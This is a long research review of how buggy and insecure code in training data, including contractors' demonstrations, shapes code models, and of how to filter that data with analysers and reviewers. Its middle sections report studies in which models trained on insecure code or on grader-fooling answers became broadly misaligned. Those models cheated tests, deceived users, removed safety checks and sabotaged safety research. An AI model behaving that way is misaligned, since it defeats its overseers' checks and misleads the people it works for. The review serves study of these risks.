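| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The researchers then gave each model the code before the line and had it write five continuations at a temperature of 0.8. They counted a continuation only if it matched the bug or the fix exactly. In all four groups, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix. They did so most when the training data contained only the bug, and least when it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the training data made StarCoder2 slightly more likely to write the fix, but made little or no difference to SmolLM3. StarCoder2 behaved much the same at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

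The differences between groups suggest that models repeat bugs from their training data, but they don't prove it, because the groups also differ in other ways. Bugs in the last group survived more than twice as many commits as the average bug, perhaps because they looked like ordinary code, and a model might readily produce such lines even if they weren't in its training data. Retraining on cleaned data, as in the filtering experiments, avoids this problem.

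### Why the probabilities and the output disagree

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the buggy and fixed versions of a line. One of their measures scores each version by the probability of its least probable token. Even when the training data contained only the buggy version, the fix scored higher in 77% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model.

A model can give the fix a higher minimum token probability and still write the bug more often, because the probability of writing a line is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose each version has two tokens, and the model gives the bug's tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25 and the fix's tokens 0.3 and 0.3. The fix has the higher minimum, but the model writes the bug with probability 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%, and the fix with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

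The geometric mean, which averages over the whole line, more closely reflects what the model will write. The table shows the share of pairs in which each measure favoured the fix for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model.

| Found in the training data | Least probable token | Whole-line average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 68% | 62% |
| Neither version | 76% | 57% |
| Both versions | 73% | 51% |
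| Only the bug | 78% | 44% |

The whole-line average shifts towards whichever version the training data contained. The minimum favoured the fix more strongly when the model had seen only the bug than when it had seen only the fix, although Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the minimum captures something more fundamental about correctness. Line length may explain part of this odd difference. A longer line has more chances to contain an improbable token, and the fix was the longer version in 59% of the fix-only pairs but 48% of the bug-only pairs.

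The Mellum-4B results add less support than they seem to. In the groups with both versions or neither, the model's published figures are identical to StarCoder2's on six of the seven measures, which looks like a copying error.

The training data affected the models' preferences more for some kinds of bug than for others. All the models preferred the right operator, such as a plus or a minus sign, whichever version they had seen. With wrong numbers, they often preferred the version in the training data. Mellum-4B's whole-line average favoured the fix in 87 of 118 such pairs when the data contained only the fix, but in 56 of 158 when it contained only the bug. The surrounding code often shows which operator makes sense, but a number such as a time limit can be arbitrary, so the model has to rely mostly on memory.

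### A sample made of real mistakes

Every pair in the collection comes from a place in a program where a programmer made that mistake, so the collection contains an unusually large share of places where mistakes are easy to make. The preference for bugs in this study therefore doesn't mean that models usually write faulty code.

This effect can be large. Suppose programmers make mistakes 2% of the time in nine tenths of situations and 60% of the time in the rest. A model that imitates them perfectly will make a mistake about 8% of the time overall. But if researchers test it only on cases where a programmer made a mistake, it will make one about 47% of the time.

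Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that bugs written by people may look "natural" to a model, and that these bugs had got past any testing and review. The test also makes the fix hard to find because it shows only the code before the line, while the reason for the fix may be in another file or a user's complaint. A correct line that differs from the programmer's fix counts as matching neither version.

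The 2023 experiment that supplied their processed data has similar limits. Jesse and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and models like it wrote the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix, but they did not check which versions the models had seen in training.

In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, Fan, Gao and colleagues gave Codex 113 programming-contest tasks published after its training data ended, which avoided selecting for human mistakes. Codex failed to solve 67 of them, and the researchers classified its 335 wrong solutions. Some contained slips that human contestants also make, such as using the wrong operator or variable, which the researchers expected from a model trained on human code. But 57% of the failures involved an unsuitable algorithm, a mistake that people and models could both make simply because the problem is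 hard.

### Buggy code in the prompt

Researchers can also put bugs in the prompt to test whether a model imitates them, which doesn't require knowing its training data. OpenAI did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs, such as counting one item too many, than after correct examples. This gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

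Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but their advantage was smaller when the prompt was buggy. The paper's explanation is that buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data better is also more likely to continue a buggy prompt with more bugs.

The Codex paper considered fine-tuning on high-quality, bug-free code as a remedy, but warned that most people find such code difficult to write. It suggested filtering existing code instead of paying people to write it.

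The later paper *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested whether models could recover from an existing bug by having them finish partly written HumanEval programs. Their success rate fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1% when the opening contained a potential bug. They did better, at 4–9%, when given no opening. In 90% of the failures examined, the model's usual continuations were the same with the bug as without it.

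More recent models seem less easily influenced by a bad example. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on 200 vulnerable functions from real projects. Each model wrote code after seeing the vulnerable function and, separately, after seeing the repaired one. The vulnerable example raised the rate of vulnerable output by only 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The results were similar even when the researchers told the models to imitate the example.

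Secure examples in the prompt didn't help either. About 45% of the output was vulnerable whichever example was used. Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that the flaws reflect patterns learned in training rather than the example.

The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. On average, 48 vulnerabilities per model appeared only after the vulnerable example and 31 only after the repaired one, which is less balanced than the paper suggests. The researchers also used a statistical test for independent groups, although both groups contained the same 200 functions. Comparing the results function by function would have been more sensitive. The experiment also does not directly contradict the Codex result, which concerned ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

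### Smells in the same places

*Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared models' answers to 1,000 Java tasks with solutions from textbooks and the programming forum Stack Overflow. The four models, released between 2021 and 2023, wrote code with 42% to 85% more smells per solution than the human code. Topics with more smells in the human solutions also tended to have more in the models' solutions, with a correlation across topics of 0.67 to 0.77 for each model and 0.79 for the models' average.

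We would expect this pattern if models learned smells from people, but task difficulty could also produce it. Paul and colleagues counted smells per solution, not per line, and found that more complex tasks had more smells in both human and model code. An inheritance task, for instance, takes more code than a basic exercise, which gives both people and models more opportunities for poor design.

Paul and colleagues describe a finding by Feischl and Kern that points more directly to training. When models translated programs from one language to another, the translations resembled code with the code smells typical of the new language, and did not carry over those of the original. The models had presumably learned the new language's smells in training.

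### How often newer models write secure code

Published security rates vary widely, mainly because the tests differ. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that four leading instruction-tuned models wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. Asking the models for secure code didn't help much.

| Test | Models | Result when the request didn't mention security |
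|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2024 | Four instruction-tuned models | About 60% secure |
| *Broken by Default* (2026) | Seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% to 52% without a detected vulnerability |
| *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) | Recent frontier models | 22% secure on average |
| Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Six frontier agents | 16% to 25% both working and secure |

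*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compares 380,800 programs that 32 models from seven families, including OpenAI's and Google's, wrote for the same 119 tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest ones did, so the falling percentages don't mean that models are getting worse. No family closed the gap between working code and secure code. Some weaknesses persisted in most models, such as copying a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. The newest OpenAI and Google models also made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

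Wu, Ge and colleagues ran a much harder test. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had agents write replacement code from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack succeeded. The agents' programs worked in 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25%.

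As with the Java bugs, the researchers chose places where programmers had already made mistakes, and for most of the tasks they favoured the harder cases. The 25% figure therefore does not estimate how often Claude Fable 5 writes secure code in everyday use.

Recent models can write much safer code when asked. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge*, a general request for secure code raised the average rate of secure code from 21.8% to 84.3%, and naming the specific weakness to avoid raised it to 95.4%. *SecureForge* (2026) similarly found that more than 13% of frontier models' output remained vulnerable after a general request, even when the prompt included the analyser's guidelines. Most of the insecure code in these tests therefore comes from the models' default behaviour, and only a small part from lack of knowledge. That behaviour may reflect common habits in public code, or training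 that rewards code for working without checking its security.

### Tracing a flaw to contractors' work

These comparisons cannot separate contractors' mistakes from everyone else's. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched public pretraining code, not paid demonstrations. A commercial model that pastes a username into an SQL query could have learned this from a public project, a contractor, another model's output or a grader that never tested for attacks. A contractor who learned from the same tutorials as open-source developers would make the same mistake, so even a close match between contractors' errors and a model's would not show where the model learned them.

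The results from He and colleagues suggest that many security flaws predate fine-tuning, because the pretrained versions of their models also wrote insecure code frequently. Adding pairs of secure and insecure programs to the fine-tuning data raised the share of secure code the models wrote to about 90%, so fine-tuning can reduce these flaws. But the added examples were public and automatically collected, and contractors' code could have a larger or smaller effect.

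A company could measure that effect by testing its model just before and after training on the contractors' code, then searching that code for the errors that became more common. To rule out other causes, it would also need to train a second copy of the model on the same tasks with the faulty answers corrected.

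## Experiments where flawed code changes behaviour outside coding

Training on flawed code can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to programming. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. But all the code in that dataset was insecure, and the flaws looked deliberate. Honest mistakes scattered among good code are much less likely to have this effect. Shortcuts that cheat a test are a greater concern, because even a small share of them in the demonstrations can lead to widespread cheating after reinforcement learning.

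### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers on many other subjects, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Harmful behaviour on unrelated topics after training on narrow flawed data is called emergent misalignment, after the original paper's title.

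How often training on flawed code changes behaviour outside coding depends on the questions asked. The usual figure is 20%, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this comes from eight questions selected afterwards because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. When the prompt resembled a coding task, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

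Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing it to a class on secure programming. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second dataset contained the same flawed code as the original, the flaws alone can't explain the harmful answers, and it also mattered whether the user had asked for insecure code.

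The class control did not prevent harmful answers as fully as it first seemed to. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the questions also mentioned preparing material for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

Many models don't become broadly misaligned when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. The effect appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented it while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. Because that task was writing insecure code, a model can pass a test for broad misalignment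 and still write vulnerable programs.

### Inferring the author from the code

Betley and colleagues suggested that the class request gives an innocent reason for the insecure code. Without that request, the answers look like the work of someone who wants to harm the user, and the model learns to write like such a person.

A rough calculation shows why the share of flawed examples should matter. Suppose an honest but fallible programmer writes insecure code on 30% of tasks, and a saboteur does so on 95%. One insecure answer multiplies the odds that the author is the saboteur by about 3.2, and ten in a row multiply them by about 100,000. But if only three of the ten answers are insecure, the odds fall by a factor of more than three million. If the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the answers provide almost no evidence of who wrote them.

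*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the mechanism by which training on flawed code changes behaviour outside coding. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened the features that had changed most.

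The most influential feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several other influential features were linked to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. In their account, strengthening a malicious character makes the insecure answers more probable, which lowers the training loss, but also brings out the character's other behaviour.

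"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports reinforcement learning experiments in which o3-mini, a reasoning model, became misaligned after being rewarded for insecure code or bad advice. The model received only a score for each answer, so it had no text by a malicious author to copy. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

Work in 2026 has partly confirmed this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the relevant pattern in a model before any misaligned fine-tuning.

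Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree that the model switches to an evil persona. They found that it became most harmful on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that they simply instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. They also converted training examples between requests for advice and requests for code, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. Flawed code may therefore be a relatively weak cause of harmful answers in conversation, and its effects may appear mainly when the model is asked to program.

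### When models learn to cheat

Training a model on answers that exploit a scoring method can also affect its behaviour outside coding. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues assembled short writing and coding tasks whose instructions stated how an evaluator would score the answer. Each task had one answer that raised the score without doing what the user wanted and another that made an honest attempt, according to *RH-Detect* (2026). The cheating answers were harmless in themselves, but training on them still caused emergent misalignment. The effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4.1, which stayed aligned after training on the honest answers.

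Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a narrower effect when the cheating was confined to code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated to pass tests. The model gave no harmful answers on their main evaluation, but it deceived users more often, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. It was also more willing to remove safety checks.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose graders could be fooled. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to fool the graders also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. Later training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, but up to 70% of it remained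 on some tests when the models worked as agents.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used 103 coding problems whose tests expected wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. In most runs the model learned to cheat, eventually on nearly every problem. Misalignment rose at the same time in those runs, but not in the runs where the model never learned to cheat.

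This is close to what could happen if a contractor writes a faulty test, because the test rejects correct code and rewards any trick that gets past it. But Jose and Stastny made every test in the set faulty, and their prompt gave the model hints about the available tricks. Most tests in a commercial set would be sound, and its prompts probably wouldn't include such hints.

### Naming the flaw in the training prompt

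The class control suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer changes each training prompt to request the unwanted behaviour explicitly, leaves the answer unchanged, and removes the request when people use the model. The request makes the flawed answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on coding shortcuts in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on MBPP problems whose solutions worked only for the test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts included a suitable instruction, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than after ordinary training on the same data. Even when every training solution was a shortcut, the model solved more problems than before fine-tuning with two of the four instructions,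 presumably because it had still learned to follow the request and write valid Python. When half of the solutions were correct, it improved with all four.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to the insecure-code dataset. Telling GPT-4.1 during training that it was a malicious assistant nearly eliminated its harmful answers to unrelated questions. So did an instruction that described a coder whose work often contains subtle errors. A nearly identical instruction that did not mention errors did not help. On the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, harmful answers fell from about 20% to about 3%.

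However, the inoculated models in this experiment still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that their instruction addressed the broad misalignment rather than the coding habit. Wichers and colleagues' instructions described the shortcut directly, which may be why they reduced its use.

Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has started using it to train Claude models. Jose and Stastny also found that it worked, although they cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. The instruction seems to be needed during the training in which the model learns to cheat. When Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable, it endorsed the idea but became even more misaligned once it learned to cheat.

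Inoculation can also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. The model gave harmful answers even when the instruction was innocent, such as one to be as truth-seeking as possible, and the rate of harmful answers reached 31% under the worst instruction. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training material.

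Misbehaviour was less common in conditions closer to Anthropic's. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers. In tests that included the training instruction, the model misbehaved in 21.6% of cases after training on another model's answers and in 11.6% after training on its own. Adding written reasoning to the training examples also reduced misbehaviour.

To inoculate a model against contractors' errors, a company would have to know what kind of error to describe in the training instructions. It wouldn't need to know which examples contained the error, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added such instructions to clean data. On one of their datasets, though, the model became worse at following instructions. The method also seemed to become less effective with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became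 more likely to misbehave when asked.

### Smaller shares of flawed data

Contractors' code is never wholly flawed, so the experiments that mix good and bad data are more relevant. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of insecure code. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code examples were insecure, whereas 25% bad examples were enough when the data was health advice. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which no harmful answers had yet appeared.

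The high threshold for code may partly explain why Ouyang and colleagues' GPT-4o coding models stayed morally aligned. Differences in how the two teams generated their data or measured harm may be just as important.

Good data can also reverse the effect quickly. After insecure code had misaligned a GPT-4o model, Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its harmful answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

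These tests didn't check for conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues checked for it in models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when an instruction told the model to put its answer in a Python template. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the training data.

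All the code in these mixtures was insecure and the good examples were conversations, so a request for code always signalled that a flawed answer would follow. This makes the 5% figure less comparable to realistic error rates than it sounds. Another of their experiments shows the effect of such a signal, using models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions safely but gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests for something to do on a boring fishing trip.

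Contractors' work mixes secure and insecure answers to similar requests, as OpenAI's mixtures did. Nothing in the prompt reliably separates them, unless the errors are concentrated in one type of task or one supplier's batch. Dubiński and colleagues point out that companies obtain training data from different internal teams and outside providers, often in different formats. If one provider's work had a distinctive format and was mostly flawed, a model could learn to associate that format with flawed answers.

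A much smaller share of flawed examples can affect whether a model takes shortcuts, even if it doesn't become broadly misaligned. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming task, which they could solve properly or pass by tampering with the problem or the test. They collected about 15,600 passing answers from the model o4-mini as demonstrations. In about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated.

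After supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations, the models hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any answer that passed the test, and some models began to cheat within 100 steps. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles, using the same type of cheating as in the demonstrations. It didn't learn to cheat when it went through reinforcement learning without them.

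Some models were less susceptible. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 hardly cheated at all, and smaller models often needed a larger share of bad examples. The cheating spread to other programming tasks, but Khalifa and colleagues didn't test for harmful behaviour outside coding. Their result still shows the risk of checking a model only after supervised fine-tuning, when the influence of the bad demonstrations was almost invisible.

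### Would contractors' mistakes have the same effect?

The training answers that caused emergent misalignment were written by language models, and all of them were insecure. Wang and colleagues also tried human-written code. They selected 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, a collection taken from public projects, and had GPT-4o write a request for each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the pairs and compared it with a version trained on secure functions from the same collection.

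Both versions soon began giving muddled answers, some of which counted as harmful. Among versions that were still coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were harmful. Training on the vulnerable functions was only slightly more harmful than training on the secure ones, and not consistently. It also barely activated the toxic persona feature. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human-written answers, the models trained on them became less muddled and less misaligned, which suggests that the unfamiliar style was part of the problem.

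Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles contractors' errors, and its result is reassuring because every function was vulnerable. Contractors' code mixes good and bad answers, so it should be even less likely to teach a model to write like a saboteur. But the models became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so the coherent versions may have seen too few examples to show a later effect. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

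| Training data | Who wrote the flawed answers | Flawed share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Betley and colleagues | Language model | 100% | Harmful answers to 20% of selected questions, 6% of a wider set |
| Insecure and secure code, Wang and colleagues | Language model | 75% | Mild misalignment |
| Insecure code and conversations, Dubiński and colleagues | Language model | 20% | Under 0.4% harmful on ordinary questions, 22.3% with a coding template (GPT-4o) |
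| Vulnerable open-source functions, Wang and colleagues | People | 100% | Under 1% harmful while the model was coherent |
| Puzzle solutions, Khalifa and colleagues | Language model | 1.2% | Up to 96% cheating after reinforcement learning, no test outside coding |

This evidence also has a more worrying reading, because training data can do harm that nobody intended. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) identified examples in Tulu, an open collection of fine-tuning data, that made a model less safe although no attacker had planted them. Larger models were more susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, and leading commercial models are probably larger than most that researchers have tested. The replications used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open models, not the strongest models of late 2026. Standard tests can also miss misalignment that appears only in response to a cue, and a company that doesn't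 know its data is flawed wouldn't know which cue to try.

Ordinary bugs and vulnerabilities probably don't change a model's behaviour outside coding, because an off-by-one error or a pasted username has an obvious innocent explanation and most of the surrounding examples are sound. This is less certain for shortcuts. A contractor who hands in code that only appears to work is deceiving the customer, much as the models in these experiments did, and such code can pass the tests that companies use to select demonstrations.

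## Finding flawed examples without running them

Several methods can find faulty demonstrations among the much larger number of sound ones without tests, so that a company can keep them out of training. Static analysers search the code for known patterns, people and language models read it, and statistical methods measure how a model responds to it. Together, these methods can filter out a good deal of insecure and careless code. They work least well on errors that many programmers make, which are also the errors a model learns most easily.

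### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5% of a company's 10,000 demonstrations are flawed, and a detector catches 80% of the flawed ones but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 400 of the 500 flawed demonstrations and 950 of the 9,500 sound ones, so only about 30% of its 1,350 flags are correct. If the company drops everything flagged, it keeps 8,650 demonstrations, of which 100 (1.2%) are flawed.

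In general, if *f* is the flawed share, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *cf* / (*cf* + *a*(1 − *f*))

False alarms make up a larger share of a detector's flags when flawed examples are rarer. If 1% of the examples were flawed, fewer than 8% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Such flags can still save reviewers a lot of time. OpenAI's contractors took about 50 minutes per review. At that pace, reviewing all 10,000 demonstrations would take about 8,300 hours, while reviewing only the 1,350 flagged ones would take about 1,100.

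A company needs both rates for this calculation, but developers of security analysers seldom publish them. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 analysers. It found 182 papers that simply counted the vulnerabilities a tool detected, 39 that gave a catch rate and 9 that gave a false alarm rate.

### How static analysers read code

Bandit, a free security analyser for Python, turns each file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements, and runs small checks on parts of the tree, according to its maintainers at PyCQA. One check, documented in Bandit's *B608*, looks for SQL statements assembled from pieces of text. It reports them with low confidence, or medium confidence if the code passes the text straight to a command such as `execute`. This check would catch the version of `find_user` that pastes in the username, but it also flags harmless queries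 built from fixed values because it doesn't trace where pasted values come from.

CodeQL, from the code-hosting company GitHub, converts a program into a database and searches it with queries. Many of its security queries trace data from a source, such as a web form, to a place where it could do damage, such as a database command. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* distinguishes ordinary data flow analysis from taint tracking. If `x` is untrusted and the program computes `y = x + 1`, ordinary data flow analysis follows only `x`, while taint tracking also follows `y` because its value depends on `x`.

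Tracing data from user input to execution avoids many false alarms, but the tool has to be able to follow the whole path. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user asked why CodeQL had missed a query-building function that Bandit flagged. A member of the CodeQL team replied that a function that only builds and returns a string is safe by itself. CodeQL reports an injection only if user-controlled data enters the string and the program then executes it. CodeQL also had no model of Pandas, a data library that the user's program apparently used.

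This is a serious limitation for demonstrations, which are often short pieces of code without the surrounding program. `find_user` receives the username as an argument, and nothing in the function shows that a visitor typed it. CodeQL might therefore miss an insecure demonstration that Bandit would flag.

Semgrep matches patterns that resemble the code they are meant to find. It can also trace data through a program, but the free edition does this only within a single function. According to Semgrep's *data flow overview*, the tool includes paths that can never occur, which causes false alarms, and doesn't track individual items in a list, which causes misses. It ignores constructs it doesn't support, so a clean report may mean that Semgrep didn't analyse part of the code.

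None of these tools would detect the `LIKE ?` bug, which is visible only next to the request.

### How many faults the analysers catch

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human judgement on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Each task was designed to test for one weakness, and reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the programs. Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 52% of its flags were correct. CodeQL caught 34%, and 67% of its flags were correct. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from these numbers, and the last three columns apply them to the 10,000 demonstrations.

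| Detector | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Demonstrations flagged | Flags that are right | Flawed share after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 1,350 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 3,300 | 8% | 3.4% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 1,190 | 14% | 3.7% |
| Semgrep and CodeQL agree | 30% | 6% | 730 | 21% | 3.8% |

On these figures, filtering with Semgrep would discard a third of the data and still leave nearly half of the flawed examples. Filtering would probably remove less good data than this suggests. The tasks made vulnerabilities likely, so even the sound programs performed risky operations. Reviewers also checked for only one weakness per program, so some of the false alarms may have been other real faults. Improta and colleagues found few false alarms among Semgrep's reports, but they counted any accurate report as correct, including those of minor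 lapses in good practice, whereas Firouzi and Ghafari looked for specific vulnerabilities.

Other studies find low catch rates. In *SAGA*, Marquer, Bianculli and Briand (2026) tested Bandit, Semgrep and two other tools on 108 known vulnerabilities in Python packages, and none caught more than 60%. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's standard queries found 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities. These faults had already reached published software, so they may be harder to spot than a contractor's pasted username.

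Analysers do worst when they have to separate faulty code from its corrected version. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran several versions of three analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. For every version, a vulnerable snapshot received more reports than a fixed one between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to chance. In one project, CodeQL gave the same warning before and after the repair, because the repair had changed something else. Semgrep reported success on every run, although 79% of its cases contained parsing or timeout warnings.

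Large C projects differ greatly from short Python demonstrations, but preference data often pairs similar programs. An analyser that reports the same unrelated warnings for both answers doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Adding a second analyser helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit and Semgrep together flagged 515 AI-written programs. Bandit flagged all of them, so Semgrep, which flagged 363, added none. A second detector with the invented rates would reduce the 100 remaining flawed demonstrations to 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. If it missed the same 100, it would remove only sound demonstrations, another 855 of them, and the flawed share would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%.

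False alarms are easier to reduce because they tend to share causes. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined 500 false reports from the ten CodeQL queries with the highest false alarm rates in a set of Java projects. Adjusting the queries to recognise the common causes removed 81.8% of those reports. A company could do the same after reviewing a sample of flags from its own data.

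### Checking the reviewers

Human reviewers can notice that a contractor misread the task, but a company also needs to know how much the reviewers miss. It can estimate this by having two people review the same code separately. Suppose the first finds 40 faults, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults in the code, there are about 60 in total, so the two reviewers together found 50 and missed about 10.

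The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If neither reviewer recognises SQL injection, the estimate leaves out every injection.

Planting known faults avoids this problem for the kinds of fault the company thinks to plant. If a reviewer finds 60 of 100 planted faults, the catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. If the same reviewer reports 120 real faults, there were probably about 200 in total. Planting sound programs measures false alarms in the same way. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, though.

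Reviewers seem to do better when they know what to look for. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program for a named weakness. A second reviewer independently checked 108 of the programs and agreed with the first almost perfectly, at 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. The developers in CodePrefBench were asked only a general question about security and overlooked most of the vulnerabilities.

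### Newer critic models

CriticGPT read one answer at a time, but its successors can search a whole software project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex model. The reviewer can run code as well as read it. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Access to the rest of the project and the ability to run code helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further.

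OpenAI's researchers wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit outweighed the cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so the company accepted missing some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. For the automated checks that score a model's code during training, the researchers accepted more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. Screening demonstrations is more like scoring code during training, because losing one sound example usually does little harm unless examples of its kind are rare.

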